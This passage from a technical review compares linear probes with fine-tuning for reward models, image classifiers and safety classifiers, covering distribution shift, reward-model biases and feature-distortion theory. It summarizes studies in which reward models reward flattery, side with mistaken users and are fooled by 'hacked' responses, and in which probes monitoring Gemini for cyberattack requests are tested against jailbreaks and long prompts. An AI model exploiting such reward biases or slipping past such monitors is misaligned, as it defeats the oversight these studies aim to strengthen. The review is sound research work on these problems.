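The choice of training pairs can matter as much as the choice of method. A probe trained on captions with single words or numbers changed scored 74.7% on the VL-RewardBench pairs without overlap, while the model fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored 72.7%. On the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the probe scored lower, at 57.4% against 61.3%. Neither result isolates the effect of fine-tuning, because the probe and the fine-tuned model were trained on different pairs. The edited captions are also 2.4 times as long as the RLAIF-V responses, so the probe trained on far more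 text.

### A frozen head that learned to recognize human authors

One of the worst results in the study came from a probe. Li and colleagues trained this head, like their others, as a linear probe on the frozen 2-billion-parameter model. Each training pair had two captions for the same image, with the preferred one written by a person and the rejected one by the model. The probe scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance.

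They conclude that it had learned to tell human authors from machines. In the benchmark's pairs, models wrote both responses, and the learned direction tended to favor the worse one. The head also made results worse when it chose the best of 16 model-written captions. Between 41% and 43% of its choices mentioned objects that were not in the image, compared with 37% to 41% of random choices.

A second head was trained on pairs in which the preferred response was one of the model's own captions and the other was an edited copy of it. It scored 68.9%, the same as a head trained on edited human captions. Training on model-written text therefore did not lower the score when both captions in a pair had the same author.

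In the failed head's training data, human authorship always matched the preference label, another case of perfect aliasing. Li and colleagues report no fine-tuned model trained on the same pairs, so the probe's 36% can't show which method handles this cue better. But it shows that a probe can transfer worse than guessing even when the cue is less simple than length.

### Safety classifiers and prompted rivals

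Developers also use probes to detect dangerous requests, because the monitored model has already computed the activations and the probe adds almost no computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with Gemini models prompted to classify each request. The results show how probes perform on shifted data, but they don't test probing against fine-tuning, because the prompted models weren't trained on the probes' labels.

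The probes were trained on short prompts and conversations. The tests included long prompts, often with the request surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, and jailbreaks, which are rewordings or additions meant to get past a model's safeguards. The table shows error rates in percent. The last column is a weighted average over all nine tests, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

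| Classifier | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed jailbreaks | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | False alarms, harmless security conversations | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 13.6 | 75.4 | 8.6 |
| Attention probe over short windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 11.5 | 2.6 |
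| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 0.7 | 19.7 | 2.0 |

The ordinary linear probe misses almost every long attack because it averages its score over all tokens, and a 500-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes less than 0.06% of that average. The second probe is trained in the same way, but at test time it computes a moving average of the scores that gives half its weight to the newest token, and then takes the highest value. This fixes the failure on long attacks but causes false alarms on three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. The way a probe combines token scores can therefore greatly change how well it transfers, even when it learns its direction in the same way.

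The third probe is nonlinear. It passes each activation through a small neural network, then weights the tokens within windows of ten and uses the highest-scoring window. Kramár and colleagues selected it for further tests, and its weighted error is less than half that of the ordinary linear probe. They write that a variant outperforms all the prompted models, but their main table gives the variant an error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The uncertainty is too large to rank the three reliably.

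The probes were also tuned more than the prompted models. Each probe was the one that performed best on validation data out of 100 training runs, and its decision threshold was chosen on the same data. The prompted models used one fixed instruction, although eight alternatives did not perform significantly better.

*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) compares probes with fine-tuned models. The probes were trained on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, using activations from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. On the WildGuardMix test set, the linear probe had an F1 score of 86.9. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that are flagged). The prompted GPT-4o-mini scored 86.6, and two models fine-tuned as safety filters, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, scored 76.9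 and 69.9. But the filters were trained on other data, while the probes were tested on the kind of data they were trained on, so the result can't support a claim that probes transfer better.

In the same study, Oldfield and colleagues also tested their probes on other datasets. Besides the linear probe, they trained a small neural network and a polynomial probe, which adds products of activation entries to the linear score. If a looser fit helped transfer, as the weak-fit explanation holds, the linear probe's performance should have improved relative to the other two on new data.

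| Test data | Linear probe | Neural network | Polynomial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (same source as training) | 86.9 | 87.8 | 88.5 |
| ToxicChat | 46.3 | 53.0 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI moderation data | 66.3 | 67.4 | 69.0 |

The probes rank in the same order on both new datasets, and on ToxicChat the linear probe falls further behind. All three perform much worse than before, partly because the datasets differ in what counts as harmful. For example, ToxicChat labels a request for bikini wallpapers as harmless, while the two nonlinear probes flag it. Oldfield and colleagues conclude that the probes learn something specific to their training set about what should be allowed.

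*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025) compares probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B with monitors that require more compute. It also combines the two, using a separate language model to examine cases where the probe's output is uncertain. Whether fine-tuned or only prompted, these monitors are different networks from the probed model, so any difference in accuracy reflects the underlying models as well as the training method.

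Prompting can also beat probing on the same model. Li and colleagues' probe on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, ahead of GPT-4o at 65.8%. But on Multimodal RewardBench 2, the Qwen model scored 64.6% when asked to judge the responses in words and 59.9% through the probe. The model could evidently make distinctions that the probe's direction did not capture.

### Easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong training

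Two older lines of work tested both probes and fine-tuning on a different problem, learning from supervision that is easier or less reliable than the final task. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase et al., 2024) used easy questions as training data and tested on hard ones. It tried linear probes, fine-tuning with QLoRA (LoRA applied to a compressed model), and solved examples in the prompt. Easy examples in the prompt worked surprisingly well for Llama-2-70B, but that method trains neither a probe nor the model's weights, so its success doesn't show whether probes or fine-tuning generalize better. The shift is also milder than most in GENIES, because the easy and hard questions belong to the same task.

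In weak-to-strong experiments, a small model labels the training data for a larger one, to stand in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues mostly fine-tuned both models, but they repeated the experiments with linear probes on frozen models. The trends were similar, and fine-tuning gave better results. They valued the probes mainly as a fast way to test ideas.

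This result favors fine-tuning, with two reservations. The probes and the fine-tuned models were trained on different labels, because the small model that supplied them was a probe in one setting and a fine-tuned model in the other. The experiment also tested how the methods handle mistaken labels, not unfamiliar questions, since the test questions resembled the training ones. Still, if fitting the training labels less closely were enough to protect against bad supervision, the probes should have done well.

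Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, repeated the same kind of experiment at hundreds of pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B. They trained reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, using a linear head on a frozen network. At about the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, the larger model did not outperform its small supervisor, but at later ones it did. On one dataset, the accuracy of a linear probe explained about 90% of the variation in the weakly supervised head's performance.

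That fits the idea that later generalization depends on a representation built during pretraining. But the correlation is less surprising than it looks, because both quantities come from linear readouts of the same frozen activations. Yao and colleagues do not compare these heads with fully fine-tuned ones, so their results don't show whether updating the weights would have preserved or destroyed the benefit.

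A theoretical analysis by Xue and colleagues suggests that a fine-tuned head that fits a flawed training set more closely than a probe does not necessarily generalize worse. They studied weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The strong model can reproduce the weaker model's mistakes on the training examples and still avoid them on new ones. This happens when the mistakes lie outside the main directions of the strong model's representation, so that it has to memorize them case by case. The researchers tested a measure based on this analysis on 52 language models and found that it predicted weak-to-strong performance, including when they fine-tuned whole models.

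### Who wins where

The table lists the direct comparisons with fine-tuned models. It leaves out the ready-made safety filters, which were trained on other labels, and the prompted models.

| Comparison | Winner | Size of the lead | Was the comparison equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, RLAIF-V pairs, 2 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | 6.9 points on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, 5.5 on VL-RewardBench | Probe had more passes and a selected layer |
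| Same study, edited captions, 2 billion parameters | Probe | 10 points on Multimodal RewardBench, of which length may explain 6 | Fine-tuned run came from an earlier series |
| Same study, edited captions, 8 billion parameters and above | Tie on Multimodal RewardBench | About zero | Probe's layer selected on this benchmark |
| Same study, edited captions, 32 billion parameters | Probe on VL-RewardBench | Not given as a number | Fine-tuning stopped early |
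| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, mistaken labels | Fine-tuning | Not given as a number | Each method had its own weak supervisor |

The probe did best when the two responses in a training pair differed almost only in the property of interest, and when a linear readout of the frozen model could already separate them. In those cases it also benefited from a well-chosen layer. Fine-tuning did best on ordinary preference pairs, which the probe could barely fit. This pattern comes largely from single runs in one study of vision-language models, so it is a reasonable first guess for a new case rather than a rule.

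The pattern also differs from the one in GENIES, where the probe gained most when the training data contained a strong misleading cue. With edited captions, the probe gained when the training data contained few such cues. A probe's advantage on a benchmark can therefore come from relying less on a misleading cue or from using a good signal that was already there. The shared-direction explanation predicts only the second.

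## Which cues fine-tuned heads rely on

Under the shared-direction explanation, the fine-tuned head does worse because it fits cues peculiar to its training set. To support this, a study has to show that the head depends on a misleading cue and that the dependence comes from the training set. Research on reward models provides plenty of evidence of such dependence. The source of the dependence is much less clear, because the pretrained model already has some of the same preferences.

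### Agreement with a rule for predictable text

In the GENIES experiments by Clymer and colleagues, the untrained model picked the response with lower perplexity, meaning the more predictable one. Across the 69 shifts, the LoRA-tuned model's accuracy on target data correlated strongly with the accuracy of this rule (r = 0.7). The tuned model agreed with the rule on 70% of target examples and with the right answer on only 66%.

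The tuned model agrees with the rule on the examples that both get right and on those that both get wrong. If the two percentages weight the examples in the same way, the examples that both get wrong must outnumber those that only the tuned model gets right, which means the tuned model gets most of the rule's failures wrong too.

This is odd, because a reward model's output layer starts from random weights. Swapping the labels "good" and "bad" in the training data would reverse its preferences, so nothing in the method favors predictable text. The shared errors also don't simply come from tasks being too hard for the model. It is nearly perfect on most of the target tasks after training on them, and its performance after that training hardly correlates with transfer (r below 0.07).

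The head might have learned the rule from the source data, where it works fairly well. There are many ways to get an answer wrong, so wrong answers tend to be harder to predict. In that case, source data on which the rule works better should produce heads that share more of its errors. Clymer and colleagues measured the sharing as

$$\frac{P(\text{both wrong})}{P(\text{at least one wrong})}.$$

The rule's accuracy on the source data barely predicted this quantity (r = 0.2).

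Clymer and colleagues also trained on data where the rule of choosing the more predictable text is usually wrong, mostly by turning the benchmark's test sets into training sets. A head that had learned to use perplexity should then prefer unpredictable text and do worse wherever the rule does better. But the correlation between the head's accuracy and the rule's disappeared without turning negative. They don't treat this as decisive, because many of these training sets are narrow and offer other cues. In the sycophancy data, for example, the preferred responses often contain the same words.

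### Features that come from pretraining

Clymer and colleagues offer an alternative explanation, that fine-tuning more readily picks up features that are common in pretraining text. For instance, a head might learn to reward text that sounds like a helpful, agreeable person. Such text is common on the internet and therefore predictable, so the head would often agree with a rule that favors low-perplexity text without using perplexity itself. They call their evidence for this explanation weak.

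A dataset-specific cue should stop affecting the head when developers switch to a training set without it. But a salient pretrained feature could cause errors in heads trained on many different datasets. A probe on the frozen model could rely on that feature too. If such features cause most of the head's errors, there is less reason to expect a probe to avoid them.

Later work supports a role for pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models trained on different base models had different value biases, even when the source and amount of preference data were controlled. These differences were consistent with differences in the base models' log probabilities. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that most of the ten reward models it tested give higher scores to more common English words, and suggests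 that base-model preferences influence the scores. The test scored only single-word responses to a few prompts, so it is weak evidence about full responses.

Pretraining can't fully explain these failures, though, because the same pretrained model fails differently after different training. On the GENIES sycophancy test, LoRA scored 94% after training on visual-pattern puzzles written as text, but 42% after training on the usual mixture of instructions and exam questions. When the instruction asked for a wrong answer, LoRA scored 42% after training on Python code and about 10% after training on the mixture.

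### A length rule that survives counterexamples

Putting six target examples among the 650 training examples completely changed LoRA's results on most of the shifts that Clymer and colleagues tried, including sycophancy. On the shift from short preferred answers to long ones, however, the tuned model kept preferring short answers even when 10% of its training examples, or about 65, contradicted that rule.

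The training loss had fallen almost to zero, so the model must have fitted the counterexamples too. Clymer and colleagues suggest that it memorized them early enough that it never had to give up the length rule. A model can fit such a training set perfectly by using a rule that is right 90% of the time and memorizing the few exceptions.

This is the clearest case in GENIES of a tuned head still relying on a cue from its source data. But the model also chooses the short answers on this test before fine-tuning, so pretraining may have reinforced the rule. The experiment also doesn't show that a probe would do better, since Clymer and colleagues ran it only with LoRA. A lightly regularized linear probe can also memorize exceptions when the activations have more dimensions than there are training examples.

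### Biases in current reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them near the top of a public ranking. They also tried to remove the first four biases in the table by computing a mass-mean direction for each and deleting the component along that direction from the last activation before the head.

| Cue | Test | Result | Effect of removing a direction |
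|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Make a correct math answer longer | Oldest model scores it higher, several newer ones lower | Bias shrinks |
| Hedging | Add "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer | Accuracy falls by 22.6% on average | Penalty shrinks |
| Position | Move the correct option within a list | Differences of 2% to 28% | Bias shrinks in three models |
| Agreement with the user | User suggests a wrong answer to a question the model can judge correctly | Model sides with the user in 24% to 63% of cases | Useful agreement suffers as well |
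| Style of particular language models | Correlate scores with how typical a text is of each model | About 0.1 on average, 0.2 to 0.4 at most | No result reported, but Fein and colleagues expect it to resist removal |

The length result suggests that the training data affects which cues a model relies on. Developers curated the newer models' data to remove the preference for long answers, and several of these models now score short wrong answers above long correct ones. The base model also affects how often a model sides with a mistaken user. Three of the five models share a training pipeline but start from different language models, and they sided with the user in 24%, 31% and 43% of cases. Two models built on Llama-3.1-8B with different pipelines did so in 31% and 58% of cases.

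Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for the origin of such biases in the training data. They studied four reward models trained on the same preference pairs. A language model rewrote responses to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible, and people judged 100 of the resulting pairs for each feature.

The reward models scored the version with lists higher 89.5% of the time and the longer version higher 60.1% of the time. Favoring lists isn't necessarily an error, since people mostly preferred them too. But for jargon and vagueness, the reward models' scores went against the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

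In a sample of 2,500 training examples, annotators picked the response with lists in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response had them. For jargon, the figure was just 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may turn slight patterns in the data into strong preferences. The test may exaggerate this effect, because when two responses differ almost only in jargon, even a small weight on jargon can determine which one the model picks.

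The researchers then added training pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature, and fine-tuned the models again. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length, and it rose slightly for lists and flattery. This shows that training data can change how much a head relies on a cue, but it doesn't show that the original data created the reliance.

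Removing one cue may also leave others in place. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats length, paragraph breaks, word overlap, exclamation marks and bold text as separate biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models use several correlated cues that each carry some information about quality, so correcting one shifts optimization pressure to the others. A test that removes only the length cue from the source data could therefore underestimate how much a head depends on cues overall.

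### HARVE: editing the head with the pairs that fool it

Editing the head of a trained reward model gives more direct evidence than a correlation, because the rest of the model stays the same. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) did this in *HARVE* with eight reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. Their benchmark has 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a similar-looking "hacked" one that has a flaw, such as invented legal citations or missing caveats. In the legal and compliance pairs, the two responses are almost the same length.

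The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the three or four categories of flaw on which the reward model does worst. From about 20 training pairs in each, keep the fooled pairs, in which the hacked response gets the higher score.
2. For each category $k$, average the difference between the final activations over its fooled pairs $F_k$, and scale the result to length 1:

$$\tilde v_k=\frac{1}{|F_k|}\sum_{i\in F_k}\big(h_i^{\text{hacked}}-h_i^{\text{good}}\big),\qquad v_k=\frac{\tilde v_k}{\lVert\tilde v_k\rVert}.$$

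3. Find perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the directions $v_k$, and put them in the columns of a matrix $U$. The matrix $P=UU^\top$ then projects any vector onto that space.
4. Subtract this part of the head vector, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha Pw.$$

The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over the published results for the eight models. RM-Bench is a separate benchmark, and in its hard pairs the incorrect response has the better style.

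| Version | Categories used for the edit | Other categories | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3 | 79.9 | 56.4 |
| Further fine-tuning with LoRA | 69.6 | 82.1 | 57.0 |
| Edited head | 86.2 | 80.9 | 61.7 |

The gain in the chosen categories is large. It is 21.1 points in the paper's text and slightly more when calculated from its table. One model accounts for about half of the gain on RM-Bench. Liu and colleagues also took RM-Bench into account when choosing $\alpha$, so it isn't a fully independent test. The method beat a light form of fine-tuning, which used a small learning rate, a frozen head and only 157 pairs from the new benchmark.

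Since each $\tilde v_k$ lies in the space that $P$ projects onto, the average lead of the hacked responses in the fooled pairs becomes

$$w_{\text{new}}\cdot\tilde v_k=(1-\alpha)\,w\cdot\tilde v_k.$$

At $\alpha=1$ the lead disappears, and above 1 the good responses lead. The chosen strengths ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, so every edited head penalizes the fooled direction rather than ignoring it.

The direction also contains more than the cue. In the earlier truth and length example, the mass-mean head $(4,2)$ ranked a long false response above a short true one. The difference between their activations is $(-4,10)$, meaning less truth and more length. Editing the head with $\alpha=2$ gives about $(4.3,1.3)$, which ranks the pair correctly because it puts more weight on truth and less on length. With a single category, this is a step of the perceptron algorithm, a training rule that moves a classifier's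 weights away from its errors. HARVE therefore retrains the head briefly on labeled mistakes, and its success shows that the activations still contained the information for a better head.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the fooled directions mainly reflect style. They computed a style direction from the difference between long and short good responses. Removing only the style direction lowered accuracy in the chosen categories by 0.8 points on average. Removing the rest of each fooled direction raised accuracy by 5.3 points, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. They conclude that style and the specific flaws interact. A simpler reading is that only the full direction captures the hacked responses' entire score advantage, so removing part of it leaves many pairs in the wrong order.

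They also report that the head vector aligns better with directions from fooled pairs (mean cosine 0.24) than with directions from all pairs (−0.05). The first cosine is positive because the fooled pairs were selected as those in which the head scored the hacked response higher. Also, some directions come from only three pairs.

### SteerRM: removing formatting features

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) edited activations inside the reward model and left the head unchanged. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary and then rebuild the activation from those features. The autoencoders came from earlier work on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and had not been trained on activations from a reward model.

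Sun and colleagues generated 500 pairs of responses that used the same words, one with Markdown formatting (such as headings, lists and bold text) and one without. They ranked features by how strongly and consistently the formatting activated them, and selected the top ten in the first ten layers. To score a new response, they set those features to zero, rebuilt the activations and ran the rest of the reward model unchanged.

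On RM-Bench, the correct response has better formatting in easy pairs, both responses have the same formatting in normal pairs, and the wrong response has better formatting in hard pairs. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of six reward models.

| Version | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| Formatting features removed | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |

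The edit raises accuracy where formatting misleads and lowers it where formatting helps, as expected if it removes a cue and leaves most other information intact. But much of the bias remains. The gap between easy and hard pairs shrinks from about 42 points to 30, so the ten features account for less than a third of the original gap.

The same approach worked for politeness in a small test. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to wrong responses lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and removing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

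Removing features selected on one reward model also affected the other five, but sometimes reduced their accuracy. On Tulu, it raised accuracy on hard pairs from 33.9% to 62.3% but lowered it on easy pairs from 91.9% to 54.2%. Accuracy on normal pairs fell by about ten points, so the edit must have removed useful information along with the formatting.

Sun and colleagues argue that sparse features are necessary, because accuracy fell close to chance when they subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain activations. But they subtracted that same vector at each target layer from every response, formatted or not. Fein and colleagues removed only each activation's component along a direction, and only at the last layer. Accuracy on a general benchmark then fell by less than one point.

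### Whether a probe would have avoided the cues

These edits show that fine-tuned heads use misleading cues. None of these studies trained a probe on the frozen base model with the same labels, so it is unknown from this work whether such a probe would have ignored those cues.

A mass-mean probe would probably pick up at least some of the cues. SteerRM found its formatting features with autoencoders trained on the base model, so those features existed before any reward training. Most of the top candidates were in layers 1 to 3, though, and a probe at a later layer may read them less directly. If annotators prefer responses with lists, the probe will give weight to any trace of lists in its layer's activations.

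The geometry of the head also can't establish which cues it relies on. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) measured how much each component of two reward models contributed to the score along the head vector, then swapped components' activations between good and bad responses. The size of a component's contribution did not predict the effect of swapping it (mean rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03), although this comparison used only one pair for each kind of judgment. In one of the models, the head vector had similar positive cosines with directions for confidence (0.26) and hedging (0.25). These qualities are nearly opposite, so the two directions probably share something unrelated to either.

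A fair test would train a probe and a fine-tuned head on the same preference pairs and run both on rewritten responses like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues. The two would need similar accuracy on the source data, so that a weak fit by one couldn't explain the difference. A second experiment could remove a cue's direction during fine-tuning to see whether the head learns the general signal once the cue is unavailable.

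## Whether fine-tuning damages features the probe still has

Under the feature-distortion explanation, fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the source data but leaves those of other inputs unchanged. The head is trained on the changed features, so it performs poorly on the unchanged ones. Kumar and colleagues derive how this happens in a small linear network and when a probe should do better.

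### How the distortion arises

The network in their analysis has two linear layers. A matrix $B$ turns the input $x$ into a few features, and a head $v$ combines the features into a prediction:

$$f(x)=v\cdot Bx.$$

Fine-tuning trains both $v$ and the pretrained $B$ by gradient descent on the squared error, and the gradient for $B$ is

$$\nabla_B L=2\sum_i (v\cdot Bx_i-y_i)\,v\,x_i^\top .$$

Every term in the gradient $\nabla_B L$ contains a training input $x_i$. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to all the training inputs, then $(\nabla_B L)\,u=0$, so fine-tuning never changes the pretrained features $Bu$. Features change only within the span of the training inputs, which is the set of their linear combinations.

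A two-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the correct rule is $y=x_1+x_2$ and pretraining has produced the single feature $B=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, whose value is proportional to $y$. The only training example is $(1,0)$ with $y=1$, and the head starts at 0.

The probe fits this example with $v=\sqrt2$. For the new input $(0,1)$, it predicts $\sqrt2\cdot 1/\sqrt2=1$, which is correct.

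Fine-tuning changes $v$ and $B_1$, while $B_2$ stays at $1/\sqrt2$ because the training input has no second component. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, conserves $v^2-\lVert B\rVert^2$. This quantity starts at −1, so $v^2-B_1^2=-\tfrac12$ throughout. Training ends when $vB_1=1$, which gives

$$v^2-\frac{1}{v^2}=-\frac12,\qquad v\approx 0.88,\qquad B_1\approx 1.13 .$$

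The fine-tuned network also fits the training example perfectly, but for $(0,1)$ it predicts $0.88/\sqrt2\approx 0.62$ instead of 1.

A judge that only has to pick the better of two responses will choose correctly as long as the prediction has the right sign, as 0.62 does, even if its size is wrong. The sign can still be wrong when the familiar and unfamiliar directions conflict. For the input $(-0.8,1)$, the correct answer is 0.2, but the fine-tuned network predicts about −0.18.

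The result also depends on where the head starts:

| Head at the start | Head at the end | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.13 | −0.80 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| √2 (the probe's solution) | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.37 |

All five networks fit the training example. Repeating the fine-tuning with several random heads would therefore be a useful check on real models, and it takes little compute. Large differences between runs on the target data would suggest distortion, whereas a strong cue in the training data should cause similar errors in most runs.

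The probe's success depends on the quality of the pretrained feature. With $B=(0.6,0.8)$ in the same example, the probe predicts 1.33 for $(0,1)$, and fine-tuning from a head of 0 predicts 0.73. Fine-tuning is slightly closer to the truth here because its error partly cancels the feature's error.

### What the theorem assumes and concludes

The general theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The correct answer is a linear function of some ideal features, $y=v_*\cdot B_*x$, and this rule holds for source and target data alike.
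- The pretrained features differ from the ideal ones by at most $\epsilon$, apart from a rotation.
- The training inputs leave many directions uncovered, and the target inputs vary in those directions.
- The pretrained features depend partly on the uncovered directions.

With $L_{\text{target}}$ for the mean squared error on target data and $w_*=B_*^\top v_*$, Kumar and colleagues prove that at every moment of fine-tuning

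$$\sqrt{L_{\text{target}}}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\;\varphi^2/\lVert w_*\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_*\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right).$$

Here $k$ is the number of features, $\sigma_{\min}$ is the mean square of the target inputs in the direction where they vary least, and $\cos\theta$ measures how far the features extend into the uncovered directions. $\varphi$ measures how badly the starting head $v_0$ matches the ideal one, with $\varphi^2=|(v_0\cdot v_*)^2-(v_*\cdot v_*)^2|$. When both inputs have a mean square of 1, the formula gives 0.24 for the two-dimensional example and the actual error is 0.38, though the example has too few dimensions to meet all the conditions.

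The proof also shows why early stopping can't solve the problem. The features never change in the uncovered directions, so the head has to come close to $v_*$ to give correct answers there. A randomly initialized head starts far from $v_*$. The conserved quantity ties the head's movement to that of the features, so by the time the head is right for the uncovered directions, the features in the covered directions have changed enough to cause errors there.

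A probe makes no error on the target data if the features are perfect and the training data cover enough directions to determine the head. As the features approach perfection, the ratio of the probe's target error to the fine-tuned network's approaches zero. On source data, the fine-tuned network has the lower error whenever the features are imperfect, because only fine-tuning can correct them there.

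Real networks are not linear, but fine-tuning may change them in a nearly linear way. Sun and Raskutti (2026) prove in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization* that a very wide transformer stays close to a linear approximation around its pretrained weights. The distortion still occurs under such an approximation. In the example with the head starting at 1, it predicts 0.80 for $(0,1)$, which matches the exact calculation to two decimals.

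Under the theorem, the probe has an advantage even when there is no misleading cue and no direction that separates true from false in unrelated tasks. The theorem does require one linear rule that works on both source and target data, but that rule can be about anything, such as which animal a picture shows. So outperforming a fine-tuned head is not enough to show that a probe has found a task-general direction.

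### Results on images

Kumar and colleagues compared fine-tuning with probing on ten distribution shifts for image classifiers. Fine-tuning was more accurate on source data, averaging 85% to the probe's 83%, but less accurate on target data, averaging 59% to the probe's 66%. The table gives the target accuracies in percent.

| Shift | Probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: sketches to photos, clip art and paintings | 79.7 | 55.5 |
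| ImageNet-R: photos to artistic renditions | 70.6 | 52.4 |
| ImageNet-A: photos to unusually difficult photos | 45.7 | 27.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch: photos to sketches | 46.4 | 40.5 |
| FMoW: satellite images of North America to Africa and Europe | 36.6 | 32.0 |
| Living-17: some kinds of an animal to other kinds | 82.2 | 77.8 |
| STL: CIFAR-10 images to another collection | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Entity-30: some kinds of an object to other kinds | 63.2 | 60.7 |
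| ImageNetV2: a close replication of the source data | 69.7 | 71.5 |
| CIFAR-10.1: a close replication of the source data | 82.7 | 92.3 |

The probe wins on eight of the ten shifts, and fine-tuning wins on the two where the target data closely replicate the source data, as the theory predicts. The first three shifts, which all use CLIP, a model pretrained on a very large collection of web images and captions, account for almost nine tenths of the probe's total lead. On the other seven, its lead averages only about 1 point. On DomainNet the probe also did better on source data, by 89.4% to 84.5%, so fine-tuning had a more general problem there. Kumar and colleagues suggest that DomainNet's training set of about 20,000 images was too small.

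They also varied the pretrained model while keeping the Living-17 task the same. MoCo-v1 and MoCo-v2 are two versions of a method for pretraining on unlabeled images.

| Pretrained model | Probe, source | Fine-tuning, source | Probe, target | Fine-tuning, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 92 | 96 | 66 | 71 |
| MoCo-v2 | 96.5 | 97.1 | 82.2 | 77.8 |
| CLIP, smaller network | 94.7 | 94.7 | 78.6 | 67.3 |
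| CLIP, larger network | 97.5 | 97.8 | 87.6 | 81.5 |

With the weakest features, from MoCo-v1, fine-tuning is more accurate than the probe on both source and target data. The probe's lead over fine-tuning is largest for the smaller CLIP network, even though a probe on that network has lower target accuracy than a probe on MoCo-v2, so the lead doesn't simply grow with the quality of the features.

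Direct measurements of the features support the theory less strongly. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of source images by an average of 0.0188 and those of target images by 0.0167. Source features moved more, as the theory predicts, both here and on three of the four other datasets Kumar and colleagues measured. But the target features on Living-17 still moved almost 90% as far, while in the linear network, features in uncovered directions don't move at all. Distance is also a crude measure, because features can move a long way without becoming less useful if they all move in the same way.

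Early stopping helped little, as the theorem implies. Even when Kumar and colleagues used target data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning reached 61.3% on average. The probe reached 67.1% when they chose its regularization the same way.

### Fine-tuning from the probe's head

If a poor starting head causes the damage, starting from a good one should prevent it. Kumar and colleagues first trained a probe, copied its weights into the head, and then fine-tuned the whole network. In the two-dimensional example, this gives the correct answer because the probe already fits the training data, so fine-tuning has no error to reduce and leaves the weights unchanged.

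On the ten real shifts, this two-step method averaged 85.7% accuracy on source data and 68.9% on target data, higher than either method alone. On Living-17, the features of source images moved by 0.0011, about 17 times less than under ordinary fine-tuning.

This is hard to reconcile with the weak-fit explanation. The two-step method transfers almost 10 points better than ordinary fine-tuning even though it fits the source data at least as closely, so a looser fit can't explain its advantage.

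Other ways of protecting the features helped less than the two-step method. On Living-17, ordinary fine-tuning reached 77.7% on target data in this set of runs. Training the head ten times as fast as the body raised this to 80.4%, and penalizing changes to the body's weights raised it to 80.0%. Freezing the body and training a second network beside it gave 81.0% but lowered accuracy on source data. The two-step method reached 82.6%, about the same as the probe's 82.2%.

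The same experiment would be informative for a reward model, and an improvement from the two-step method would be good evidence of distortion. A lack of improvement could mean either that distortion is unimportant or that the probe has learned the length cue as well. If the source data confound quality with length, the probe's head will probably put weight on length too, and fine-tuning will start with that mistake.

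### A new head on a tuned body

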